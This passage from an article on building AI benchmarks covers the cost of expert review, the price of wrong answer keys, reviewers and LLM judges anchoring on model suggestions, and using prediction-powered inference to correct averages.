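Coding tasks are the most expensive of these to write by hand. According to *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), each task in the human-written benchmark FrontierCode took software maintainers more than 40 hours, or $3,600 at $90 an hour. The *Harvesting* project instead had models build tasks from records of programmers working with AI. It produced 242 tasks from 338 candidates, using under two hours of computer time and about 18 million input tokens (pieces of text) per task. Most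 of those tokens were repeats of earlier input, which cost less. Automated checks approved the tasks, so the saving is worthwhile only if those checks catch the kinds of flaw that auditors found in SWE-bench.

How a builder pays reviewers can affect the labels. In BanTMedQA, the benchmark of Bangladeshi medical questions, Ahmed and colleagues paid physicians 5 taka (about four US cents) per rating, and a rating took about a minute. This was slightly below a government physician's starting hourly pay, and physicians could earn more by rating faster. That incentive may be one reason why the two sets of ratings hardly overlapped in the answers they rejected. Li and colleagues paid experts only for the items they kept when collecting real-world errors, which discourages experts from rejecting doubtful items. Hourly pay avoids both incentives but gives the builder less control over the total cost.

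### What a wrong key costs

Finding a wrong answer key after release is expensive. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a total of 1,430 reviews, and identified 249 broken tasks. At an hour and $90 per review, each broken task cost about $517 to find. By the time OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, developers had spent eight months raising the best score from 23.3% to 80.3%.

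Most of this loss falls on people other than the builder. The builder pays for an extra review, but every laboratory that uses the benchmark benefits from the corrected answer key. Builders therefore have too little financial reason to review carefully, unless they use the benchmark heavily themselves or someone else funds the review.

When the loss has a price, a builder can work out how many reviews to buy. Let *e* be the chance that an item is still flawed, *s* the chance that one more reviewer catches the flaw, and *L* the loss if nobody does. Another review at price *c* is worthwhile if:

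*e* × *s* × *L* > *c*

A faulty GDPval task wastes at least nine hours of expert grading for each model. At $90 an hour, that is about $5,670 for the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested. If 10% of tasks are flawed, each reviewer independently catches 60% of the remaining flaws, and task authors repair what reviewers find, the first extra review saves an average of $340 per task, the second $136, and the third $54. At $90 per review, only the first two save more than they cost. If reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, the second might also cost more than it saves.

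A wrong answer key for an automatically marked multiple-choice item wastes almost no marking time. The loss depends on how people use the scores, such as to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, and is much harder to price.

### Ways to divide the work

In one arrangement, a model proposes labels and experts decide. For EHR-Bench, the Chinese recruitment benchmark of 8,336 items, models generated some of the résumés and suggested some of the labels, and another model flagged possible errors. Three recruitment experts then made the final decisions. Yang and colleagues report that a separate audit confirmed 395 of 400 records, or 98.75%. On 474 records with category labels, two annotators working independently had an average kappa of 0.86.

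A benchmark may test the same models that helped to build it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote half of EHR-Bench's generated résumés, and they finished first and third in its ranking. Experts labelled these résumés, and the rankings don't show that either model benefited. But the top four models were within 0.52 points of each other, so even a slight advantage on résumés a model had written itself could have changed the order.

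A model can also screen every item and pass only the suspicious ones to experts. For SWE-Bench Pro, this cut the engineers' work from a possible 3,655 reviews to 1,430. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) also used human review only for labels that its automatic stages couldn't settle. Even so, 32 student annotators spent 455 hours over two and a half months on these cases.

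That project spent about $3,200 on model calls and only $2,500 on people, partly because some annotators were volunteers. At $15 an hour, the human work would have cost about $6,800. Hard cases take longer than ordinary ones, so passing only 20% of items to experts saves less than 80% of their time. Experts never see the flaws that the model fails to flag, and these were a large share of the known errors in MMLU.

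Experts can instead review a random sample, which shows how often the model is wrong, including when it is confident. Li and colleagues combined sampling with automated screening. They generated about 4,000 laboratory instructions, each with one deliberate error, and kept 2,400 that passed automatic checks. Five biologists with doctorates then reviewed 400 of the 2,000 reserved for testing. If each item had one reviewer, the review cost $2,000, or $1 for each of the 2,000 test items.

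### How a model's suggestion sways reviewers

When a model proposes a label, the reviewer may accept it too readily. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. In the main part of the experiment, workers tagged 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing COVID-19 and vaccines with themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

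A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested tags as plain text, as text labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's tags that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

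The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The control group applied one tag, for people who based their vaccine decision on data, to 4 quotes, while the group that saw suggestions as plain text applied it to 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the tags. Its answers were the same in each comparison, but its average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's tags and 0.79 against tags from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama 3.1's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the tags came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

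Some of the extra agreement could be improvement, because a suggestion can remind a worker of a theme they missed. The study had no independent standard to separate this from deference to the model. The workers were not experts, the themes were open to interpretation, and both models are now old. Experts with a clear guideline might defer less, but a better model's mistakes would also be more plausible. In any case, a benchmark builder shouldn't use an answer key to score the model that suggested its labels.

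Workers who saw the suggestions also took longer, which may be because they had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. But they felt more confident in their answers.

Reviewers differ in how easily they accept AI suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that AI had placed on tables of company emissions. Those with a more negative view of AI changed more labels, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they left fewer errors in place. More than half of the annotators skipped the survey about their attitudes, and this group behaved much like the annotators who were favourable to AI.

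Models are also influenced by earlier labels. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave model judges a previous score as background information, and the judges' ratings moved towards it. In a test where the judges assigned categories, a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made and reversed about 10% of their correct judgments. A builder who uses one model to check another should therefore hide the first model's label from the second.

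### Judging first

The most direct safeguard is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) did this in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI help and once without, at least four weeks apart. In the AI session, each student marked what they saw, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence before the screen showed the AI's answer. The student could then revise the diagnosis.

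With both answers recorded, researchers can count how often reviewers changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer. Baltay and colleagues didn't compare this interface with one that shows the AI's answer immediately, so their study doesn't measure how much judging first reduces the AI's influence. A reviewer can still switch to the AI's answer at the second step, but the first label is kept, and the benchmark builder can use it to measure agreement or as the gold label.

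The study also shows that the apparent benefit of AI help can depend on the answer key. AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the X-ray collection's original labels. Baltay and colleagues then had one radiologist and two trainees grade the 50 images again, and the graders found 23 too uncertain to label. When the new grades for the other 27 were used as the answer key, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

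The AI had learned from labels in the same collection. If those labels often miss early arthritis, the AI will miss it too, and a student who accepts the AI's mistake will be scored as correct. The new grades are not clearly better, since the three readers' kappa was only 0.38 on whether arthritis was present. But a builder who tests a workflow combining people and a model against labels from the same source as the model's training data can easily overestimate how well it works.

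OpenAI's engineers also judged first in the SWE-Bench Pro audit. Mercor goes further in a pilot study, advertised as *Business Domain Expert* at $60 to $80 an hour, by having each expert complete a realistic task before ranking five models' attempts at it. Someone who has just done the task should notice a missing step more easily, but doing it takes much longer than reading the attempts.

MRMR, by contrast, showed its annotators the supposedly correct answer and an AI-generated explanation before they judged whether the answer was right, and warned them that the explanation might be wrong. This helps annotators with unfamiliar material, but makes their judgment a weak check on the answer key.

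Builders can also measure how much suggestions influence their reviewers by withholding them from a random share of items and comparing the labels, or by planting some wrong suggestions. If reviewers accept 20 of 50 planted errors, they probably accept about 40% of the model's real errors too. If the model is wrong on 10% of items, about 4% of the final labels would then be wrong. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, because reviewers will catch obvious ones more often.

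### Correcting an average with a few expert labels

Some questions need only an average, such as the share of items that are flawed or the share of responses that meet a criterion. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates an average from many model labels and a few expert labels. A model labels *N* items. An expert and the model both label another *n* items, drawn at random from the same pool. Then:

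estimate = average model label on the *N* items + average of (expert label − model label) on the *n* items

The first average is precise but may be biased. The second estimates the bias, and adding it removes the bias on average. The standard error is:

√[*V*(model) / *N* + *V*(difference) / *n*]

*V*(model) is the variance of the model's labels and *V*(difference) is the variance of the expert label minus the model label.

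Suppose a builder wants to estimate the share of flawed items in a large pool. A model labels 10,000 items and calls 18.3% flawed. The model and an expert both label another 300 and disagree on 15. The expert finds flaws in 10 that the model passed and accepts 5 that the model called flawed. The expert's flaw rate on these 300 items is therefore higher than the model's by (10 − 5)/300, or 1.7 percentage points. Adding this to 18.3% gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

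The variance of a yes-or-no label with an average of 20% is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The variance of the difference is only about 0.05, because the difference is zero on 95% of items. The standard errors are:

- with the 300 expert labels alone: √(0.16/300) = 0.023
- with the model labels as well: √(0.16/10,000 + 0.05/300) = 0.0135

The 95% margin of error falls from 4.5 points to 2.6. To get the same precision without a model, the builder would need 0.16/0.0135², or about 880 expert labels. The model's labels therefore replace about 580 expert labels.

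Whether this saves money depends on the prices. With GPT-5.2 Pro at $0.36 a label, the 10,000 model labels cost $3,600, so they save money only if an expert label costs more than about $6.20. At the $5 that Li and colleagues paid, buying more expert labels would be cheaper. Labelling the whole set with a self-hosted model would cost about $25, so if that model were as accurate, it would almost always be worth using.

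More model labels would help very little here, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 differences. Even with unlimited model labels, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 960 expert labels. A poor model that disagreed with the expert on 20% of items, equally often in each direction, would give a standard error of 0.026, which is higher than with the expert labels alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a weak model's labels less weight.

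The expert has to label a random sample, not the items the model flagged, and has to judge them without seeing the model's labels. Suppose the expert in the example had seen those labels and let 5 of the model's 10 missed flaws pass. The two kinds of disagreement would then cancel, and the estimate would stay at 18.3%. That estimate would be less accurate, but its standard error would fall to about 0.011, so the builder would have more confidence in it.

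Prediction-powered inference corrects the average but doesn't change individual labels. In the example, about 500 of the model's 10,000 labels (5%) are wrong, and the method can't identify them. A builder can use it to estimate that a fifth of the items are flawed, but not to turn the model's labels into a reliable answer key.

### Fewer items or more

A benchmark builder with a fixed budget can buy a small set of thoroughly checked items or a much larger set with more errors. MMBench-Live is a strong argument for the larger set. Its automated pipeline produces an update of about 6,000 items in one to two hours for about $30. By the paper's estimate, doing this by hand would take one to two months and cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. Frequent updates also give models less chance to memorize the answers. People who checked samples found 96% of the answers correct, which would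 leave about 240 wrong answers in 6,000 items.

Suppose that an item with a model-checked answer key costs $5 and that 5% of these keys are wrong. A thorough expert check costs another $55 per item and corrects any wrong key. Suppose also that model A answers 90% of items correctly and model B 88%, that the wrong keys are spread at random, and that neither model ever gives the answer listed in a wrong key. The table compares what $30,000 buys under each option.

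| Design | A's expected score | Standard error | A's lead over B, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, all checked by experts | 90% | 1.3 points | 1.0 |
| 6,000 items, none checked by experts | 85.5% | 0.5 points | 2.9 |
| 3,000 items, about 270 checked by experts | 90% after correction | 1.4 points | 2.0 |

The last column treats the two models' results as unrelated. In practice, models tend to fail on the same items, which makes a lead easier to detect in all three designs.

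The large unchecked set is best for showing that A is better than B. To measure how good A is, the small set works best, because extra items in the unchecked set only make its wrong figure of 85.5% more precise. The mixed design applies prediction-powered inference to the score, using a match with the unchecked key as the model label and a match with the expert's key as the expert label. It measures A's level almost as well as the small set does and detects A's lead over B twice as clearly.

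The case for adding more items is weaker when models are close to a perfect score. If a model answers 98% of items correctly and 4% of the answer keys are wrong, about two-thirds of its apparent failures are due to wrong keys. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, and wrong keys would still tend to be more common among the hard items.

The cost of running a benchmark can also determine how large it should be. A program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers for almost nothing, so a builder can afford a large set and pay experts to check the items that decide the ranking. When experts have to grade every response, as in GDPval, each additional task takes at least nine hours of expert time per model, so a smaller set of well-checked tasks is usually better.
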